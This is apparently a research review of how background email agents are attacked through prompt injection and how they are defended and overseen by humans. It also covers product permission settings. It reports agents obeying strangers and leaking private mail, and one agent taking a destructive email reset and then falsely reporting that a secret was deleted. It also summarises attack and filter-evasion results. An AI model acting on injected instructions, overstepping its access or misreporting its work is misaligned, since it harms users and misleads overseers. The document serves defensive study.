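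AgentDojo's standard attacks have fixed wording, so a defense can score well just by recognizing it. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) instead gave an attacking model six rounds to improve each attack, telling it only how often each version had worked. They tested ten defenses on five models. A filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

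Attacks also succeeded more often when the user left more of the task open. Without a defense, the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request named the action and all its details, such as changing an address to the one given. They succeeded in 63.9% when the agent had to look up a detail, such as the amount of a bill, and in 87.5% when the request left the action itself open, as in "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard in place, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request gave the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when it left the action open. An open request lets the attacker present the harmful action as one more item on the list, so the filter finds nothing that looks like an order.

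Of the attack test results, this one most directly supports giving agents narrow tasks. "Summarize my new email" specifies the action, while "deal with whatever came in overnight" lets the senders choose it. Ma and colleagues sorted existing tasks by hand rather than wording the same task three ways, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

### 839 people against one email assistant

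For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest with a set-up close to the morning digest. A simulated user asked an assistant to summarize recent mail or answer a question about it. Participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send an unauthorized message. They knew which defenses were in place, got feedback on every attempt and faced no penalty for failing. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts.

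In the main phase, fewer than 1% of the 370,724 submissions succeeded. For an attack to succeed, the assistant had to retrieve the email, the defense had to miss it, and the model had to send the right content to the right address. Emails that escaped detection triggered the sending tool in 4% of cases, compared with about 19% for those the defenses caught. Wording an email subtly enough to pass a filter apparently makes the model less likely to follow its instructions.

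A low success rate per attempt offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. In one setting, participants had to extract a budget figure from another email through an assistant that ran on GPT-4o-mini. Of the teams that tried, 60% eventually beat a text filter, 32% beat a language model that judged each email, and 17% beat all the defenses combined. Across all settings, successful teams failed an average of 89 times against the filter and 506 times against the judge before they succeeded. In a second phase with stronger defenses, nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini.

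Text filters do badly because legitimate emails also often contain instructions, such as "please send me the figures by Friday". When Abdelnabi and colleagues tuned their filters to let through every legitimate test email, the filters caught only 60% to 68% of the attacks that had worked in the main phase. During the contest, the researchers had accepted false alarms on up to 5% of legitimate emails. At that rate, a filter on a real inbox could withhold up to one legitimate message in 20 from the agent.

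Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed contest attacks on newer models. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5, which had failed at most 0.2% of the time on older agent benchmarks. A near-perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do against inventive people. The researchers also had a model write 500 new attacks based on the contest's successful patterns, with no chance to refine them. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

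### How well the 2026 models resist

An attacker needs only one success, so pass@k is the relevant measure. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates for that older model: 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two rates would be 38% and 99%. The measured rates are lower, evidently because every attempt failed in some scenarios while an early one succeeded in others.

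Newer models do much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that an attacker has an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports a fall from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, which also withstood all attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The two companies may have used different selections of attacks, so these figures can't show whose models are more robust. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as the company's most robust so far on an external injection benchmark.

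OpenAI also tested its always-on dots agents, in the closest test so far to a background agent's daily work. In each of 100 simulated runs, a dot received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a second test, an automated attacker used the dot's responses to refine single emails, and none of its 2,638 attempts succeeded either. In the runs OpenAI inspected, the dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, held back the risky action and notified or asked the user.

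This result is less conclusive than it looks from the totals, for two reasons. First, if a dot that resists one attack tends to resist them all, the 100 runs are the better sample size, and zero failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3% of runs. Second, the attacks came from GPT-Red, the kind of automated attacker OpenAI uses to train its models to resist injection.

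Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and how they asked for confirmation. OpenAI revised the rules that tell a dot when to ask, which solved the problems in the scenarios it retested. Some known vulnerabilities remain, but OpenAI judged the launch acceptable because the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several apps. Ma and colleagues measured the same weakness to permissive instructions in a much weaker model.

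### EchoLeak, a flaw in a real product

In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how an outsider could email an employee and later receive private data that Copilot could read, even if the employee never clicked a link or opened the email. When the employee next asked Copilot about something sensitive, the answer could include content that the employee's software loaded automatically, and the request for that content sent the data out.

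The attack got past Copilot's filter for injected instructions, its rule that removed outside links and its limit on where the interface could load content from. Microsoft fixed the flaw. According to Willison, companies promptly fixed almost all reported cases of this kind, usually by blocking the route through which data left.

EchoLeak still required the employee to ask Copilot a question at some point. A scheduled digest would remove that step, because the program starts on its own and reads the email.

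### Six live agents and twenty researchers

For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), researchers set up OpenClaw agents and invited colleagues to break them. Six named agents ran on separate cloud machines, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, lasting memory, a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line, and they could rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them over two weeks. The paper describes eleven cases, and in many of them the researchers simply asked, without using hidden instructions.

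The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One researcher told an agent that time was short and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent supplied 124 records, and then the full text of nine messages that had nothing to do with the researcher.

Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number contained in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent the full text, including the number, a bank account and medical details.

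**Excessive action and false reports.** A researcher emailed an agent a secret and pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email set-up and asked for confirmation. The researcher agreed twice, and the reset cut off the agent's access to its mailbox. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the provider's server.

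The agent stopped to ask before the reset, but it asked the stranger who wanted the deletion. A checkpoint protects the user only if the program sends the request to the user and accepts only the user's answer.

Other cases included endless loops, impersonation of an owner and unsafe practices that spread between agents. Some attacks failed. For example, agents refused to help fake an email's sender and rejected an attempt to inject instructions through a broadcast message.

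Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not estimate how often they do. Their participants were looking for weaknesses, and the agents had far more freedom than most commercial products allow. The scheduled wake-ups often failed to run, and people started most of the agents' actions, so the study also provides little evidence about runs that begin while everyone is away. It is useful because it found kinds of failure that a benchmark with one user and one hidden instruction would miss.

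### Taking away one of three abilities

Filters and better training make an attack less likely to succeed, while limiting what an agent can do reduces the damage if one does. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, collect the private data and send it out. Willison dismisses products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He thinks people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding having all three together.

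Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect injections, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it changes things or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should run only with human approval or another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers harmful actions that send no data out, such as deleting a calendar.

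The rule gives different answers for three versions of an email agent.

| Version | Untrusted input | Private data | Outside action | Under the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes only | Yes | Yes | No | May run alone |
| Drafts replies | Yes | Yes | Only once a person approves | May run alone up to the draft |
| Sends replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Needs approval or must give up a property |

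**Summarizing only** keeps nearly all the value of a digest, and OpenAI's dots have a similar limit when they start a run themselves. The designer must still block indirect ways for data to get out, which in practice means the digest should not load images or other content from outside addresses. A stranger may also be able to distort the summary, for example by getting a message moved to the top of it. Meta counts misinformation among the lesser harms that its rule doesn't prevent. Saved notes add a further risk because the rule applies to one session, while notes carry over to the next. If a stranger's instruction ends up in the notes, a later run will start with untrusted text even if it reads no mail.

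**Drafting replies** for approval delays the answer and means the user has to read each draft. How well this protects the user depends on how carefully they read. Meta warns that a user may confirm without checking, and this becomes more likely as drafts pile up and the user tires of approving them.

An agent that sends replies without approval breaks the rule unless it gives up something else. It could read only mail from trusted senders, although a friend may forward a stranger's text. It could send mail only to a short list of trusted recipients, which blocks most data theft but also most replies. Or it could work without private data, like an agent that answers questions about a shop's opening hours and sees one message at a time. Each option suits some users, but none produces a general assistant that handles all of a person's mail overnight. Meta concedes that its rule fits background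 processes poorly, because stopping them for a person's approval can be disruptive or ineffective.

Telling the model when to ask for approval is a weaker safeguard than a checkpoint in the program. OpenAI tested its models with and without a written confirmation policy in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The policy cut harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of sending out private data did not improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

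### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

Other designs let the agent keep its tools but prevent incoming text from determining how it uses them. In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The surrounding software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks a consequential action if its data came from a source not allowed for that action. For the morning digest, the plan might be to fetch the mail, summarize it and save drafts. A stranger's email could then affect the wording of the summary but could not add a step that forwards invoices.

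Three related designs also limit the agent's actions. Progent and DRIFT use the user's request to determine which tool calls to permit, and ROPE checks whether sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, trace back to the user. Ma and colleagues measured how much several defenses impair ordinary tasks when there is no attack. The table shows how often adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded; with no defense, the rate was 52.4%.

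| Defense | How it works | Successful attacks | Loss of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 28.0% | A quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 15.4% | A quarter to a half |
| Progent | Limits tool calls | 7.7% | At most 7 points |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls and judges text | 6.4% | 18 points |

CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. ROPE, like Progent, reduced it by at most 7 points. The filters lost many tasks because they also removed legitimate content that the agent needed. Limiting actions was therefore safer and preserved more tasks than filtering text in several of these comparisons, though the best choice depends on the model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks worked only 0.3% of the time without any defense, while DRIFT cut completed tasks from 70.2% to 45.6%.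 A user who accepts that loss gets protection against rare or more inventive attacks.

These designs need a request that specifies the agent's task, and a digest supplies one. In a self-initiated run, the agent must read the user's mail to find out what might be useful, so there is no plan to fix beforehand. A designer can split such a run into a read-only stage that looks for opportunities and a second stage that carries out the one the user approves, with only the tools needed for that action. The user then needs to see the source of the idea, because it may have come from a stranger's email.

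## Experiments on people: interruptions and the quality of approval

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a person who receives a suggestion, reads a draft or approves an action. Some experiments record whether people want help they did not request. Others put mistakes in front of a reviewer and count how many the reviewer finds.

### When people welcome unprompted help

Experiments on interruptions mostly involve programmers, because researchers can log what a programmer does in an editor and test the finished code automatically. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students write Python for 40 minutes. The students spent half of that time with an ordinary chat assistant and half with one of three versions of an assistant that also volunteered suggestions.

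The volunteered suggestions raised the share of tests that the students' code passed by 12% to 18%, depending on the version. However, that assistant had access to the student's code, while the chat assistant had only what the student typed or pasted. Part of the gain may therefore come from better information rather than from offering suggestions unprompted. One student said they preferred it because it had access to their code.

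The frequency of suggestions affected the students' opinions much more than their results. Two versions waited 20 seconds between suggestions and offered three at a time, and 80% and 90% of students preferred them to ordinary chat. The third version waited 5 seconds, offered five suggestions and had less guidance in its prompt. Only 47% preferred it, although it raised test results by 11.6%, almost as much as one of the slower versions (12.1%). A company that measured only finished work would not notice this difference in preference.

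*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) found a smaller benefit. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, one with an assistant that mostly waited for requests and two with assistants that stepped in unprompted. The students took about 19 seconds to understand and use each response when the assistant stepped in, compared with 34 when it mostly waited, but they did not finish the programs significantly sooner. On a seven-point scale, they rated disruption at 1.6 for the assistant that mostly waited and 4.6 for one that changed code without showing what it was doing. A version with a visible cursor and status messages scored 3.8, but with so few students, the difference between 3.8 and 4.6 could be due to chance.

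### Good and bad moments

The students in that experiment acted on 53% of 398 unprompted interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. Their response depended heavily on what they had just been doing.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied the same question in ordinary work. Fifteen professional developers used an assistant on their own projects for five days. It offered to improve their code at three kinds of moment, one of which was right after a commit, when a developer saves finished work to the project's history.

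| What the person had just done | Took up the offer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted several lines of code | 73% | *Assistance or Disruption?* |
| Run the program | 67% | *Assistance or Disruption?* |
| Committed finished work | 52% | Kuo and colleagues |
| Typed an unclear request to the AI | 46% | Kuo and colleagues |
| Rejected an edit by the AI | 31% | Kuo and colleagues |

The two studies' percentages are not comparable, because Kuo and colleagues counted anyone who opened the suggestion, while the other study counted only people who gave a useful response to it. Both studies conclude that the best time to interrupt is between two tasks.

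The field evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Developers dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejected edit, but someone who has just rejected the AI's work has a reason besides timing to refuse more of it. One participant compared these offers to advertising. The unclear requests also came mid-task, and there were only 35 of them, so their 46% is not statistically distinguishable from the 52% after commits. Active users fell from 18 to 8 during the five days, although the rates stayed about the same.

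Inactivity was a poor sign that someone was free. The assistant in *Assistance or Disruption?* offered help after 30 seconds without typing or cursor movement, on the assumption that an idle person has attention to spare, but the students said they were usually thinking hard at those moments. A background agent could make the same mistake if it treats an empty hour in the calendar as a good time to ask questions.

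People also took up offers from an assistant they didn't much trust. In the survey by Kuo and colleagues, only 27% of the developers called its suggestions reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. A high rate of clicks on an agent's alerts therefore doesn't show that the alerts are right. Preferences also differed, with one developer wanting a review after every commit and another finding it annoying to keep dismissing the offer.

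A morning digest avoids much of the timing problem because it arrives when the user chose and combines many small interruptions into one. This fits the preference for overnight help that Oh and colleagues found. A digest works less well when the landlord's email arrives at noon and needs an answer by five. A sensible default is to hold everything for the digest except a short list of people and subjects the user has named. No experiment has tested this on email, and it is easier to time interruptions for programmers at their desks than for a person whose agent runs while they are out.

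### Why people stop checking

An agent that interrupts at the right moment may still get a careless answer. Factories had this problem long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The machine takes over the routine work, so operators lose practice but must still step in when conditions are abnormal and the work is hardest. Similarly, someone whose agent has answered a client for six months may no longer remember what the two sides agreed, and so cannot easily tell whether the next draft is wrong.

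People often monitor a task less closely when a machine does it, a decline called automation complacency. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when people have several tasks and their own work competes with the automated task for attention. A background agent creates this condition because its purpose is to let the user do something else.

Complacency can be a reasonable response to a reliable agent. If 99 of 100 drafts are fine, it makes sense to pay less attention to each one, but the user doesn't know which one is bad. A user may become complacent even when the agent sends only one excellent draft a week, which is too few to make approving tiring. Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests. A user who receives sixty a day may approve them without reading, even if the agent is often wrong.

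*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes one known remedy, returning control to the operator now and then. For email, the user might write every tenth reply without a draft from the agent. The user would stay familiar with the correspondence but give up a tenth of the time saved.

The kind of work that the machine takes over also matters. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that differed in the degree of automation, which is low if the machine only collects and interprets information and higher if it also chooses or carries out the action. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it left people less aware of the situation and less able to recover when the machine failed.

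A digest is at the low end of this scale, because the agent reports and the user decides what to do. A finished reply with an "Approve" button is near the high end. If the pattern holds for AI agents, users will be least prepared to notice a failure in the cases where designers rely on their approval. Researchers still disagree about how well such experiments predict behavior in complex workplaces.

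*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest comparison of people and AI working together, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This shortfall was largest in decision-making tasks.

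A reviewer can produce such a loss by overruling correct answers and accepting wrong ones. The average shows that a designer cannot assume two imperfect judges will correct each other. It doesn't show that adding an approver makes an agent worse, because in some experiments the person did better than the AI.

### How many mistakes reviewers catch

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed people through each step of reviewing an agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions.

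Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round (28%). After seeing how those solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round (51%). For comparison, the careful reviewer in the earlier checkpoint example caught 80% of errors and the careless one 20%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

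Most of them had tried to check. In only 6 of the 71 tasks did a participant rely on the automatic check alone. The others often tested the wrong thing, as the number of tasks that reached each stage shows:

| Stage of the review | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
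| Recognized what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, rereading an email draft for tone and spelling won't show that it offers the client a day when the user is traveling, so the user has to think of checking the calendar.

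Seeing a failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it may exaggerate the drop. If the pattern is real, human approval is less likely to catch the mistakes of a mostly reliable agent, because they come weeks apart.

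Knowledge of the subject helped participants fix the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. The effect of subject knowledge is somewhat encouraging for email, because users know their own clients and plans better than the participants knew the assigned code. Users also have more to lose than the participants did; one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes. But two thirds of the agent's solutions in the experiment were wrong, which gave participants far more reason to be suspicious than a good email agent would.

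### Clearer displays and false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing reviewers what a web-browsing agent had done. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants could change the agent's plan, take over its browser, approve important actions and read a log of every step. Even so, 16 of 31 completed attempts ended in a wrong result. The hardest task was working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was using an unofficial website but trusted it anyway.

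The second study compared three ways to summarize the log. Participants recognized 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative, but the participants' explanations support it. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's procedure looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the procedure easy to follow but hides the step where the agent misread a page.

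The third study compared an improved checklist, which linked to the evidence, with the ordinary log. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the checklist and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% with the log. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came from fewer rejections of correct answers. Participants were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted when they used the checklist, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the log.

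The green check marks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand and checked off a requirement whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if the log was wrong. The check marks therefore gave participants no independent evidence that the log was correct. Real products will have the same problem if the agent fills in its own checklist, since agents' reports of their work can be incomplete.

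### Where human involvement helped

The agent in those studies runs in Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft program that lets the user intervene in several ways. The user approves a plan before the agent begins, and the agent can request help when it is stuck. A component called the action guard decides which actions need approval. Its developers labeled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval.

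*Magentic-UI* (2025) reports a large gain from this kind of involvement. On 162 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, the agent succeeded on 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a user who knew how to solve them. It asked that user for help in only 10% of tasks, an average of 1.1 times in each.

The user in this test was a language model with access to human-written solution plans. The 10% figure understates its involvement, because it also commented on the agent's plans in advance and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had produced none. Some of the 21.6-point gain may therefore come from the simulated user's answers. In a second version, the simulated user had no solution plan but ran on a stronger model than the agent. The success rate was 42.6%, and the agent asked for help in 4.3% of tasks.

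These results support having the agent ask a well-informed person at a few difficult points. They show little about whether a person would notice a mistake, because the agent asked when it detected that it was stuck, and the simulated user was never busy or tired.

Choosing the right points for human review can also save a lot of reviewing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, about a quarter less. The second system was presumably better at recognizing which of its results a person needed to check.

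Twelve people also tried Magentic-UI. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but half thought adding an item to a shopping cart did not need approval. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan they had just requested. The safeguards made several participants more comfortable leaving the agent to work in the background.

That comfort was only partly justified. These were evidently the same sessions in which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted 16 wrong results in 31 attempts. An action guard can stop an unwanted payment but not a wrong price calculation, because calculating a price is not a consequential action. The user may then approve a purchase based on the wrong price.

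Approval is only one part of how developers oversee the agents they use at work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The user of a background agent usually can't watch and often isn't there to plan, which makes the limits more important and leaves more problems to catch in the review.

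### What makes an approval request useful

Suppose the agent has drafted a reply to a client named Maria, who asked to meet on Thursday. A poor approval request reads "Send reply to Maria?" and offers "Yes" and "No". A better one shows the whole reply, every recipient and any attachment, along with Maria's sentence about Thursday and the user's calendar for that day. It notes that the agent took "Thursday" to mean December 10, and it lets the user send the reply, edit it, refuse it or decide later. The user can check this version in perhaps 20 seconds, while the first requires them to search the inbox or approve the reply without checking it.

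The preview has to show the action the program will carry out, not the agent's description of it. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. A program that displays the actual cart, or the actual text and recipients of an email, avoids this error because the model doesn't write the preview.

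Evidence is most useful when it lets the reviewer catch a mistake the agent didn't notice. Original text, such as Maria's message, does this better than a summary. Participants in the design studies also valued a list of the agent's assumptions and a clear statement of what it had failed to find. A note such as "Youth price not found, estimated at $20" would have drawn attention to the aquarium error. But evidence chosen by the agent can also mislead. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display contained all the information they would have looked for.

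People can give each approval request more attention when there are fewer of them. A designer can skip approval for actions that are easy to undo, as Magentic-UI's users wanted for changes to the shopping cart, and combine related questions into one interruption, which two of those users preferred. These experiments don't show how many requests a day people can handle before they stop reading them, because none had people answer an agent's approval requests for weeks. Usage logs from deployed products come closer to measuring such habits.

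People also need time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), which fits with reading and thinking. Someone answering a phone notification in a supermarket line has little chance to do either. Requests that aren't urgent can wait for the next digest.

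Users need a practical way to say no. Four of the twelve users of Magentic-UI wanted a third option besides accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal. If "No" means doing the whole job by hand or getting the same request again five minutes later, "Yes" becomes the easiest way to stop the requests. An edit button and a field for a short correction make it easier to refuse. For consequential actions, an unanswered request should expire without the agent acting.

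The evidence for these features comes from separate findings and from what participants said they wanted. Nobody has compared approval requests in an email agent that have all of these features with a plain "Yes" or "No" prompt, so their combined effect on the number of errors caught is unknown.

### Does approval mainly shift the blame?

A skeptic could say that an approval button mainly serves to make the user responsible for the agent's errors. If a company adds the button knowing that reviewers miss about half of those errors, it may benefit more from being able to blame the user than from the added safety.

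The experiments support this objection. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving final approval to users is not enough to make them meaningfully responsible, because they can be formally responsible without understanding the work well enough to exercise that responsibility. Less experienced programmers missed more defects than experts but were not correspondingly less confident, so they had little warning that they were approving work they couldn't judge. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe the usual log of an agent's steps as "an illusion of accountability".

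Approval can still be useful. The participants studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39% of the hidden defects overall, though the share ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. If an agent would otherwise send ten harmful emails a year, stopping four of them is worth a few minutes of reading. Approval also lets users refuse an action that contains no error but that they don't want, a preference no automatic check can detect.

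The objection is strongest when the request hides what the user needs to see. A user who approves a reply for December 10 with "Traveling" displayed beside it on the calendar has had a fair chance to object. But if a purchase is based on an estimated price, mentioned once in a long log, the user has not had that chance when approving it, and it makes more sense to hold the designer responsible.

A company can find out which case its product resembles by planting errors in test approval requests, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with code, and counting how many its users catch. If they catch few, the company needs protection that works even when users approve without reading, such as a spending limit or a delay before sending an email.

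## Deployed products: what agents may do alone and what users allow

Companies that sell background agents have to decide in advance which actions an agent may take alone. Users can then loosen or tighten those rules, and usage records give some idea of what they choose.

### What the products do without asking

In ChatGPT, a scheduled or event-triggered task can use a connected app, such as Gmail, only as far as the permission setting for that app allows. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings:

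- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads anything in the app or changes it.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but requires approval for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" also approves low-risk changes automatically.
- "Allow all actions" removes the approval requests, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk.

"Allow read actions" suits the seven o'clock digest much better than "Always ask", which is the safest choice in a chat but would make the digest wait for approval before opening the mailbox. ChatGPT defaults to "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user or an employer has chosen another setting, so it may make some changes without asking.

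OpenAI says that actions such as sending an email, deleting a file, buying something or sharing health information may need extra review. These examples cover most consequential actions, but ChatGPT may refuse a higher-risk action outright instead of asking for approval. If a background agent refuses to reply to a client, the user may not find out until a day later, whereas a user in a chat sees the refusal at once.

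Users can also change the rules from within an approval request. For some personal accounts, the request offers "Always allow" next to "Allow once", so a user who wants to dismiss one request can also remove the approval step from later runs. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" for actions that need additional safety review. The settings apply to each connected account separately, so a user can give the agent more freedom in a personal mailbox than in a work one.

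OpenAI is stricter with some of its workplace products. According to its *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business*, agents that a company builds for its staff must ask before every write action by default, though the builder can switch this to "Never ask" or set rules for particular actions. The release notes *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis* (2026) describe a plugin for Apple Messages that by default requires the user to approve both the message and its recipients. This kind of preview would have helped the participants in the approval experiments.

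For dots, the read-only limit covers what OpenAI calls "proactive research". Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, explains that a dot does this when the user isn't working with it. On assigned tasks, the user decides what a dot may do alone. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists Custom Rules, where users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Ortiz reports that dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords since December 2. This probably makes consequential actions harder to recognize, because a button on a website can do almost anything.

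Anthropic's products differ in how much they let Claude do alone. Claude Tag may reply or start an investigation in a Slack channel without being tagged. With Microsoft 365, Claude can search and read, but it can't send email or change a calendar until administrators enable those tools. In the Chrome extension, according to Anthropic, the user can approve a whole plan and let Claude carry it out within the plan's limits. Approving the whole plan at once means fewer interruptions, but the user does it before Claude has read anything, and so without knowing what Claude will find.

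| Product | What it may do unasked | What needs a person's approval | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Read connected apps and make low-risk changes | Often, sending messages or changing outside data | "Allow low-risk actions" |
| OpenAI's dots | Read connected apps and look for ways to help | Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet, and whatever the user reserves | Read-only in self-initiated runs |
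| Claude Tag | Reply in a channel or start work in a thread | Nothing for a reply, though the organization limits its tools | Replies automatically until a member turns this off |
| Claude with Microsoft 365 | Search and read | Administrators must enable writing | Read-only |

In some products, a second AI model now gives some of the approvals that a person used to give.

### Adding permissions in stages

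Vendors often advise users to start with only some of what a product can do and add more later. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* tells users to run a task once in an ordinary chat, correct the result, and schedule the task when the result "looks right". In its example, the user first requests a short brief on each of the day's meetings, with links to the original emails and a note of any missing details. A second prompt schedules the briefs for nine o'clock every weekday, "without sending messages or changing events".

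The example is well designed because the links make the briefs quick to check and the standing instruction limits what the agent may do. A trial run will also catch a wrong account or a misunderstood request. But it shows little about how the agent will handle next month's mail, and because the user is present, it can't reveal a trigger that fails or an approval request that nobody answers.

Other vendors limit where an agent works or what job it does. Anthropic suggests adding Claude Tag to one channel and watching what it contributes. OpenAI starts each deployment of Presence, its agent product for companies, with one specific job, such as resolving billing issues, and gives the agent only the access that job requires. For ordinary users, Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, from December 4, 2026, draws the line between finding a better internet deal, which an agent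 may do, and committing to it by signing up.

Suppose a user wants an agent to answer routine scheduling emails eventually. The agent could take on the work in four stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the user checks |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize | Read mail and write a digest | Did the digest leave out a message that needed an answer? |
| Label | Also mark messages, but not archive or delete them | Are the labels right, and did the agent miss any? |
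| Draft | Also save replies as drafts | Does any draft have a wrong fact, date or recipient? |
| Send to known contacts | Also send routine scheduling replies to a fixed list of people | Is anything wrong in a weekly sample of sent mail? |

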